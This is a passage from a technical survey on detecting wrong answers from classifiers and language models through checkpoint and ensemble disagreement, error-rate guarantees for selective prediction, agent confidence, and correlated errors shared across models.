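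The researchers trained a standard image classifier on each of three collections and saved a checkpoint after every 50 updates. The table gives error rates, first for all answers and then after withholding the 10% with the worst scores.

| Images | All answers | Top probability | Dropout | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.07% | 2.78% | 2.87% | 1.83% |
| House numbers | 2.68% | 0.82% | 0.76% | 0.55% |
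| Cats and dogs | 3.48% | 1.13% | 1.09% | 0.60% |

The error rate before withholding was the same for all three scores, so the improvement comes from better flags, not better answers. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 165 errors were not withheld with the checkpoint score, compared with about 250 with top probability. A method that changes how the network is trained did about as well, but checkpoints work on any network whose developer saved them. Using 25 to 50 checkpoints was enough for most of the gain.

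*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes the group's later tests, compares checkpoints with deep ensembles of ten networks. The next table shows accuracy at 80% coverage.

| Images | Top probability | Checkpoints | Deep ensemble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Food | 87.1% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
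| Cars | 87.6% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.7% |

Checkpoints from one run flagged errors nearly as well as ten separately trained networks, and on cars they did better. The table adjusts for accuracy so that every method starts from the same error rate. It therefore leaves out the gain in accuracy that ten networks would normally also provide. Using checkpoints reduces the training needed, but ten checkpoints still take as many passes per answer as ten networks.

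Rounding may have made top probability look worse than it is. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with top probability stayed between 98.5% and 98.7% as coverage fell from 70% to 10%, while accuracy with the other methods rose to nearly 100%. One would expect this if thousands of probabilities had been rounded to exactly 1 and left tied, the problem that Jaeger and colleagues identified.

### Why fifty checkpoints are not fifty opinions

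Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. By the formula for panels of judges, 50 checkpoints whose errors had an average correlation of 0.9 would have only 1.1 effective votes. The thesis explains that checkpoints from one run mostly fall in a single region of good solutions, while separately trained networks fall in several. This may be why combining the two worked best.

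The score from checkpoints works despite this dependence because it measures when an answer settled, which a vote among independent networks can't do. The checkpoints' disagreement with the final answer fell quickly towards zero on correctly classified pictures, but stayed high until late in training on misclassified ones. The score isn't useful when the late checkpoints are almost identical, which, according to the thesis, can happen with very large networks or a rapid reduction in the learning rate. Changing the training data partway through causes the opposite problem, because early checkpoints then disagree with later ones for reasons unrelated to error.

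Rabanser and colleagues also describe two ways the score can fail on a single input. The answer may keep changing but end up right, which causes a false alarm, or it may settle early on the wrong label, which the score can't detect.

### Agreement across epochs and networks

Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), in *United We Stand*, measured agreement across both checkpoints and separate networks. They trained five networks on data with many wrong labels and recorded each network's answer to every test input after each epoch. An answer's agreement is its share of all the predictions for that input.

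Suppose three networks, each saved at four epochs, classify a photograph of a pig. Seven of the 12 predictions are "pig", four are "horse" and one is "cow", but at the last epoch two of the three networks predict "horse", so that is the final answer. Its agreement is 4/12, while that of "pig", the most common other answer, is 7/12, so the difference is −0.25. In the researchers' tests, most answers with a negative difference were wrong, and the vast majority of right answers had a positive difference.

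This happens because networks overfit in different ways. As they memorise wrong labels, they make new mistakes on test inputs, and these mistakes vary between networks and epochs. Right answers are more consistent across both. Stern and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, disagreement in an ensemble of simple linear models grows when all the members begin to overfit.

They then replaced the final vote with whichever answer had the highest agreement.

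| Data | Wrong training labels | One network | Final vote of five | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40%, random | 67.7% | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40%, random | 51.1% | 61.2% | 69.7% |
| QNLI, questions paired with sentences | 40%, artificial | 74.5% | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| Clothing photographs | About 38%, natural | 65.1% | 66.0% | 71.7% |

These gains in accuracy show that the record of earlier epochs contains useful information, but they don't measure how well the difference in agreement would flag wrong answers. The gains are also largest where the most labels are wrong. On animal photographs with about 8% natural label errors, the new rule was right 87.4% of the time, slightly less than the 87.9% from averaging the networks' final probabilities.

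The rule was also less robust when 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, and accuracy still fell late in training. Every network can learn the same systematic mistake, whereas random errors affect each network differently.

### Fine-tuning data for language models

Fine-tuning usually takes several passes through a fairly small set of examples, so the same measures apply. They are useful there because wrong labels make the model noticeably worse. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 2 on three tasks and found that wrong labels consistently reduced performance more than bad grammar or typing errors did.

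*DynClean* (2025) uses average margins, mean probabilities and planted errors to clean automatically labelled data for recognising names in text. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) trains a smaller model, RoBERTa, on examples written by a language model and maps the examples by the mean and spread of RoBERTa's probabilities. Daga and Ramu found that different architectures forget different examples, so a map made with one model may not suit another.

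Preference data has no fixed set of classes. Each example is a pair of answers with a label that marks the better one, but the label may be reversed or the answers equally good. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) measures how far training has moved the model towards the labelled winner, compared with a reference model, and uses this margin during training to treat each pair as correctly labelled, reversed or tied. Models trained this way won an average of 60.5% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained by the standard method, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. If the model has a mistaken preference, however, the method may reject the labels that would have corrected it.

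Any such method gets weaker as errors become more common. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), correct and reversed pairs looked clearly different when 20% or 30% of the labels were reversed, but overlapped more at 40%. Randomly reversing 50% would leave no information in the labels.

### Training in a single pass

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) therefore saves checkpoints after set numbers of updates instead of after epochs. Toneva and colleagues recorded each example only when it came up in training. In a single pass, that method gives one measurement per example, so there can be no forgetting events and the spread is always zero. The mean is that one measured probability, which is likely to be lower for text that came early,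 when the model had learned little.

A developer could instead run saved checkpoints over the same text again to compute all of the measures. Training on a passage takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so scoring all the text at three checkpoints would take about as much computation as the original training. The measurements would also mean something different, because a checkpoint saved before the model reached a passage was not trained on it, while a later one may have memorised it. A low probability is also weaker evidence of an error in ordinary text, where many words could come next, than for a picture with one correct label.

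The experiments by Toneva, Swayamdipta, Pleiss and their colleagues all used repeated passes over the training data, so they don't show that the measures work in single-pass pretraining. Comparing checkpoints on new questions is easier to apply there, since it needs neither labels nor a second pass. But an answer that changes late in a single pass could reflect either uncertainty or recent training on the relevant fact. In the second case, the new answer is more likely to be right, yet Rabanser and colleagues' score would still flag it.

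## Choosing a threshold and handling flagged answers

A disagreement score only ranks answers. To act on the ranking, an operator has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with the answers above it. Both choices depend on how common errors are.

### Why rare errors make flags less precise

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, flagging 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The table compares a system that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time.

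| | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 300 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| All flagged answers | 2,200 | 2,040 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 14% | 2.9% |
| Error rate among the rest | 2.6% | 0.5% |

In both cases, AUROC is 0.70 and the flag roughly halves the error rate among the released answers. But a reviewer has to read about seven flagged answers to find one error in the first case and 34 in the second. As a model improves, its flags therefore become less precise unless the score also gets better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

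### Setting the threshold by workload or cost

The simplest way to set a threshold is by how many answers staff can review. If they can check 500 a day, the program flags the 500 with the highest disagreement scores. This method needs no answer key, but the workload stays the same if the model gets worse, so the operator may not notice.

An operator who can put a price on mistakes can set a better threshold. Suppose a check costs $2, a missed error costs $50, and reviewers catch every error they see. Checking an answer is then worthwhile if its chance of being wrong is above 2/50, or 4%. This is a version of Chow's rule from 1970, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews along with other decision rules. In the table, checking the flagged answers costs $4,400 and prevents $15,000 in losses when 5% of answers are wrong. When 1% are wrong, it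 costs $4,080 and prevents only $3,000, so the operator should raise the threshold. A disagreement score isn't a probability of error, so to use Chow's rule the operator has to estimate that probability by grading some answers at each level of disagreement.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Selective prediction means answering only when a score passes a threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, guarantee an error rate for released answers in much the same way as Jung and colleagues did for judges, by calculating an upper limit from a graded sample. If n sampled answers would pass a threshold and k of them are wrong, one such limit is

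k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / (2n)),

where γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. The program chooses the loosest threshold whose limit is within the target. If none qualifies, it reports that the target is out of reach.

If 20 of 400 passing answers are wrong and γ is 5%, the formula gives an upper limit of 11.1% on the error rate. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 7.2%, so this threshold meets a 10% target only under the exact calculation. Trying many thresholds increases the chance that one passes by luck. The proof corrects for this by dividing γ by the number of candidate thresholds, which the operator must fix in advance.

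Dong and Shinnou tested the method on multiple-choice commonsense questions, using semantic entropy from ten samples. They repeated each test with 100 random splits of the data. The table shows results with the exact limit.

| Model | Error rate, all answers | 10% target: share released | 10% target: error rate | 5% target: share released | 5% target: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 86.5% | 9.2% | 66.1% | 4.4% |
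| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

For Vicuna, no threshold met the 5% target in 86 of the 100 splits, so the last two figures come from the other 14. The average error rate in those 14 splits was above the target. This can happen even with a valid guarantee, because a split with no threshold counts as a success. The experiments also scanned every observed score without the correction for multiple thresholds, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them.

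Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that choosing the loosest threshold that meets the error target on a sample can be a mistake. They construct a case in which an earlier method meets its target on the sample but misses it on new answers. Loosening the threshold accepts more answers, and each right one lowers the sample's error rate while each wrong one raises it, so the loosest passing threshold may have passed because of a lucky run of right answers. Their method starts from a threshold with a proven safety margin and considers only a limited number of looser ones. It controls the error rate averaged over possible samples, which is a weaker guarantee than controlling it for nearly every sample.

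The number of graded answers needed depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the target. In an example from *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the target is 10% and the true rate is 5%. An operator then needs 179 graded answers that pass the threshold to have an 80% chance of establishing the guarantee. Separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as types of question, need 450 answers per group, or 13,407 if the true rate is 9%. Very low targets require many graded answers even when the sample contains no errors. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% takes 29 error-free answers, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

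### When the inputs or the members change

These guarantees apply only if future questions resemble the graded sample, the models, prompts and sampling settings stay the same, and the grades are correct. Suppose 2% of released answers to easy questions and 18% of released answers to hard questions are wrong. If half the released answers are to hard questions, the overall error rate is 10%. If that share rises to 80%, the error rate becomes 14.8%, although the threshold hasn't changed.

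In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of questions changed. Setting thresholds for separate groups eliminated the violations for two models on one set of science questions, but lowered the share of questions they answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the method sometimes withheld every answer.

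Threshold guarantees of this kind are closely related to conformal prediction, which uses a graded sample to build a set of possible answers for each question. The sets contain the right answer for, say, 90% of questions, but this doesn't limit the error rate among released answers to 10%. Suppose the system releases an answer only when the set contains just one, and half the sets do. All the misses could fall in that half, making 20% of the released answers wrong. In tests with changed inputs, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that conformal sets exceeded a 10% limit on the error rate among released answers a third to a half of the time. The fewest violations came from setting one threshold on ordinary data and another on data chosen to imitate a change, then using the stricter one. The researchers noticed this only after the tests, so it needs confirmation.

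Replacing a member changes the disagreement scores. Suppose five models vote, and the operator releases answers with at most one dissenter. If the operator replaces one model with a close relative of another member, those two will tend to vote together. Some wrong answers that used to split the vote 3–2 may now split it 4–1 and be released. The operator should therefore set the threshold again after replacing a member. This takes little new expert work if the old graded questions have recorded correct answers and still resemble current questions, because the operator can compare the new ensemble's answers with the recorded ones. A sudden change in the share of flagged answers is a useful warning, but the error rate can rise without such a change.

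### What to do with a flagged answer

Withholding all 2,200 flagged answers in the first example would block 300 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones. This is reasonable when a missing answer does little harm. The other options can save some of the right answers, but only if the person or system checking them is accurate enough.

Replacing the flagged answers with a stronger model's answers reduces errors only if that model is right on more than 86% of the flagged questions, since the original answers are already right on 86%. If it is right on 90%, the replacement leaves 220 errors instead of 300. If it is right on 80%, it leaves 440. In the example with 1% errors, the stronger model would need to be right on more than 97%. Its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on flagged questions, which are usually harder than average.

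Human reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the 300 errors but spoils 2% of the 1,900 right answers leaves 98 errors, 38 of them new. Lin and colleagues describe a rule called learning to defer, which passes a question to an expert only if the expected improvement is worth the expert's time. The most uncertain questions aren't always the best ones to pass on. For example, a radiologist may be no better than the system at reading a badly blurred scan.

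Searching for outside evidence is most useful when none of the ensemble's members learned the needed fact, although the sources may repeat the members' mistake. Lin and colleagues recommend asking the user instead when the question is ambiguous.

### Adding the model's own confidence

Disagreement and a model's stated confidence might catch different errors, in which case combining them would help. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this on agents, language models that work in steps, here by searching for documents, reading them and answering. Each agent answered 100 questions five times and rated its confidence after each run. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures.

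| Model | Disagreement | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

Adding stated confidence didn't help. However, each model probably gave only about 20 wrong answers, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with ten disagreement scores, each based on eight runs per task, for two models on long research tasks. Confidence at the last step did better on two sets of web-browsing questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the best disagreement score. On a set of expert-level questions, disagreement did better for both models. Li and colleagues didn't test the two signals together. The studies used different models and tasks, and Mehta asked for confidence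 in a separate call after each run, while Li and colleagues asked for it throughout. An operator therefore can't assume that either signal will be better, or that combining them will help. In the tests on panels of judges, however, a score that included the judges' confidence beat vote counts on all five benchmarks.

### Disagreement on single steps

An agent can succeed or fail whether or not its runs agreed on individual steps. In Mehta's tests, agreement on the second action predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Measures that used complete runs reached 0.62 to 0.78.

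One reason is that different actions can lead to the same answer. Another is that agents change course. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent had to find a headmaster who later became an ambassador and had taught a future Nobel laureate. It first searched using only the ambassador clue, and found the man only after combining the clues. On that set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of direction, so doubt about an early step often concerned a route that the agent later abandoned.

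Agreement on a step can be just as misleading, because an agent stuck in a loop may repeat the same useless action every time. *TRACER* (2026) notes that a model can remain confident in its words during such a loop, and *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found high repetition at the most suspicious steps of failed runs. Early disagreement may also come from ambiguous instructions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that ambiguous wording affected consistency more than the choice of model did, and that 60% of first divergences occurred within two steps.

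Accurate probabilities for single steps don't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, both decided by the same coin toss. The task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, but never if one needs heads and the other tails. Longer tasks also produce more false alarms. If each harmless step has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a run with 50 harmless steps has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

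Comparing the final answers avoids some of these problems. When Mehta kept only answers on which three runs agreed, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88% for three of the four models, at 54–62% coverage. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though the number of different action sequences detected its failures with an AUROC of 0.775. So whether it is better to compare answers or actions depends on the model.

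An agent may already have done harm by the time it gives a final answer. But early warnings were weak in Li and colleagues' research tasks, where neither stated confidence nor token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through. Restarting a task after a low-confidence final answer worked better than intervening during the run. Early warnings were stronger on coding tasks, where stated confidence halfway through had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because changes to files make it harder to abandon an approach.

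### Forecasting success during a task

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can forecast their own success. At every step, the agent estimated the probability that its current action was right and the probability that the whole task would succeed. The researchers compared these forecasts with the outcome, separately for early and late steps. They also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. The study measured stated confidence, but the same protocol could test disagreement.

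The first test used 300 questions that require combining facts, with a limit of six steps. Qwen2.5 32B underestimated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 points at the sixth. An average over all steps hid much of this change. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5 32B, but was overconfident at every step.

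The second test used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent can take up to 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC for telling successful runs from failures.

| Test | Forecast of success | Step confidences multiplied together | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

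On ALFWorld, the step number was more informative than the agents' forecasts because successful runs ended early while failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing. On the questions, Gemini's forecasts clearly ranked runs better than the step number did, while the difference in performance between Qwen's forecasts and the step number could be due to chance. A disagreement score for agents should also be compared with the step number, since it might detect only that a run has gone on too long.

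ALFWorld includes a planner that can detect when an action takes the agent further from its goal. In runs with such an error, the first came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, Qwen's average confidence in the action was 86% and Llama's was 84%. The agents later regained the lost progress in about six runs out of ten, but Qwen completed the task in only 10% of them and Llama in 8%, because recovering had used up too many steps.

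## Wrong answers on which every member agrees

A disagreement score can't flag an error if every member gives the same wrong answer. Suppose five models answer 1,000 questions and each is wrong on 100 of them. On 40 questions, a common cause, such as a false statement in all their training data, leads all five to the same wrong answer. Each model's other 60 errors fall on questions that the other four get right. Disagreement can therefore catch at most 60 of each model's 100 errors.

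| Vote | Questions | First model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0, all right | 660 | 0 |
| 5–0, all wrong | 40 | 40 |
| 4–1, first model wrong | 60 | 60 |
| 4–1, another model wrong | 240 | 0 |

An operator who flags every split vote catches 60 of the first model's 100 errors. Lowering the threshold can't single out the other 40, because all 700 unanimous answers score zero and the program must flag either all of them or none. In general, if the members agree unanimously on a fraction s of a model's errors, AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2, because those errors can at best tie with right answers. Here s is 0.4, so the limit is 0.8.

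Flags are even less useful if the operator releases the majority answer. The majority is wrong on only 40 questions, but the members all agree on those 40, so none of the errors are flagged and all 300 flags are false alarms.

A score that uses probabilities may catch some shared errors if the members give the wrong answer with low confidence, but it fails when they are all confident. Adding a sixth model helps only if whatever caused the shared errors doesn't affect it, in which case the 40 unanimous errors become 5–1 splits.

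### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many programs to one specification.

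The method's reliability depends on how often the versions fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that even programs written with no contact between the teams will usually fail together more often than independence predicts. Let d be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a given input, which later work calls the input's difficulty. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability d². Averaging over the inputs gives

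chance that both fail = (average d)² + variance of d.

If failures were independent, the rate at which two programs both fail would be the square of the average failure rate. The actual rate is higher by exactly the variance of difficulty, where an input's difficulty is the share of programs that fail on it. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 5% of programs fail on each, while the other 10% are hard and 55% of programs fail on each. The average failure rate is 10%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 1% of the time. The variance is 0.0225, which raises the actual figure to 3.25%.

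When programs fail together only because some inputs are difficult, adding more programs makes these shared failures rarer. In this example, all five programs fail on about 0.5% of inputs, 500 times the rate that independence predicts, but with 20 programs the rate is below one in a million. In the example of the five models, the common cause affects every model, so d is 1 on those 40 questions and adding similar models would never expose the errors.

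Knight and Leveson (1986) carried out the classic test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

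Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Program 8, from one university, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from the other, failed on all of those tests too, although independent failures would probably not have coincided even once.

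Some of the shared faults came from natural mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results because of the computer's limited precision.

The experiment counted programs that failed together, whether or not their wrong outputs matched, so it overstates how many failures a comparison would miss. No more than eight programs failed on any test, so comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure. Comparing only programs 8 and 20 could have missed all of program 8's failures. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not apply to other software.

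### How often two language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured matching errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
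|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Most Helm questions have fewer options than most HuggingFace questions, so wrong answers match by chance more often on Helm. Subtracting the chance rate from the observed match rate, then dividing by the largest possible difference, gives similar figures of 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for HuggingFace.

The random baseline, which treats all wrong options as equally likely, is probably too low because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. The multiple-choice format can also lead models to the same wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters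 when the options were reordered, though the pattern depended mainly on one very small model.

Accidental matches are much rarer on questions that aren't multiple-choice. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in *Consensus is Not Verification*. On 53% of the questions that several models got wrong, those models gave the same answer. Mathematical mistakes may often match for the same reason as the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs, since anyone who overlooks a particular case will get the same wrong number.

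These percentages are much higher than the 9.6% of self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found to overlap between two models. Most of the gap can come from the studies' different denominators. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 300 wrong. Both are wrong on 150 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60 of those.

| Questions counted | Number | Share with the same wrong answer |
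|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 150 | 40% |
| First model wrong | 300 | 20% |
| At least one model wrong | 450 | 13% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 6% |

Kim and colleagues use the first row, which measures how alike the models' mistakes are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the third, which also depends on how often the models are wrong together. An operator who releases the first model's answers and uses the second model only to check them needs the second row, which gives the share of errors that go unflagged.

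Tan and colleagues' figure includes questions that the other model answered correctly, and it counts only errors that a model repeats in every sample. For example, the second model might also be wrong on half of the questions where the first makes self-consistent errors. If it gives the same answer as the first on 40% of the questions both get wrong, and repeats that answer in every sample on half of those, the match rate for this pair is 40% but the overlap is 10%.

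The answer format and the choice of models also affect how often wrong answers match. Tan and colleagues used free-text questions, where two wrong answers rarely match by chance, and compared two particular models. The leaderboards include closely related models, such as two Llama models that gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. None of these percentages is a general estimate of how many errors a check for disagreement will miss, so operators have to measure that on their own models and questions.

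### A failed vote can still raise a flag

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mainly tested whether voting makes answers more accurate. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five models, on questions that included common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts. No voting rule consistently beat a single answer, including rules that weighted votes by confidence.

Disagreement may still have flagged errors. Suppose five models vote on ten questions and the majority is wrong on four. If three of those four votes were 3–2 and all six correct votes were 5–0, flagging the splits would catch three of the four errors. The study's proof that internal signals can't separate right answers from wrong ones applies to unanimous votes, so a split vote can still contain useful information.

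The MATH results also show some disagreement around wrong answers. When a model's most common answer to a problem was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong samples, depending on the model. The remaining wrong samples, and any right ones, would have raised its disagreement score. On AIME, a harder competition, the most common wrong answer made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong samples.

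### Questions that every model gets wrong

The error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model in an ensemble is wrong at once. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the others. Every model misses two questions in both cases, and every pair misses one together, so the pairwise error correlations are identical. But all three models miss the same question a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second.

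Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. The study covers 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of only about 2%, and the gap widened as the number of models grew. In a smaller test on hard programming problems, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63.

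No vote can choose the right answer if no member gives it, so these rates limit the accuracy of any system that selects among the models' answers. They are only an upper limit on how often all the models give the same wrong answer, since 67 models can all be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement would then flag the question.

The result depended heavily on the answer format. In a comparison using 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate science test, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen asked 79 of them again without the options, there were ten (12.7%) that every model got wrong. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model may pick the right option by luck, which also creates disagreement. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make disagreement seem a better sign of error than it would be in a free-text conversation.

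Two studies counted matching answers across a whole group:

- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%.
- *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, most of which have ten options. All 37 failed on 160 questions, but they gave the same wrong answer on only one, and 36 of the 37 agreed on six more.

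If four models all get a two-option question wrong, they must have given the same wrong answer. Complete agreement on a wrong answer is rare among 37 models choosing from ten options, though a smaller ensemble drawn from those 37 would agree on one much more often.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answers, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Raw agreement can't establish this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore adjust for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

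similarity = (A − E) / (1 − E).

A is the chance that two models choose the same option if each draws one using its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. E is the agreement expected if the models were independent. With K options, and average probabilities of a₁ and a₂ on the right one, it is

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1).

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always giving one option a probability of 100%. Each model is right on 80 questions, and E is 0.653. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. If they choose the same wrong option on all 10, A is 0.80 and CAPA is 0.42. If they choose different wrong options on all 10, A is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, is 0.375 in both cases because it records only whether each answer is right. An ensemble of the two models would flag none of the 10 shared errors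 in the first case and all of them in the second, so CAPA is better for predicting which errors the ensemble will miss.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

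Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion. On one collection of paired answers, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a smaller open one. Using models from several leading companies may therefore provide less variety than adding a weaker model, although the weaker model's own mistakes will cause more false alarms.

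Similarity between models also affects judges that check answers one at a time. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, so a judge is likely to pass a mistake it would make itself.

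High error correlations don't always mean shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three commercial models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people. But if three forecasters all correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors after the toss are identical, although none of them made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation may likewise come from events that nobody could have predicted.

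### Where shared errors come from

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. Of the seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, six had either a wrong key or more than one correct option. A unanimous answer that contradicts the key is a good reason to check it. But faulty keys don't explain most shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate numerical quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

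Models that share training data can all learn the same falsehood. Common misconceptions appear on many websites, so models from different companies can learn them from different pages. One example may be the belief that aluminium is the lightest widely used structural metal. Gaps in the data can also cause matching errors. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model may give a common answer such as "politician", and a second model with the same gap may do the same.

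Similar architectures and training objectives may lead models to give matching answers even when no answer is correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa accounts for a fixed preference for one letter, so those models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in the string. This rules out shared factual knowledge as the only cause of agreement, but it doesn't show how many mistakes on real questions arise in the same way.

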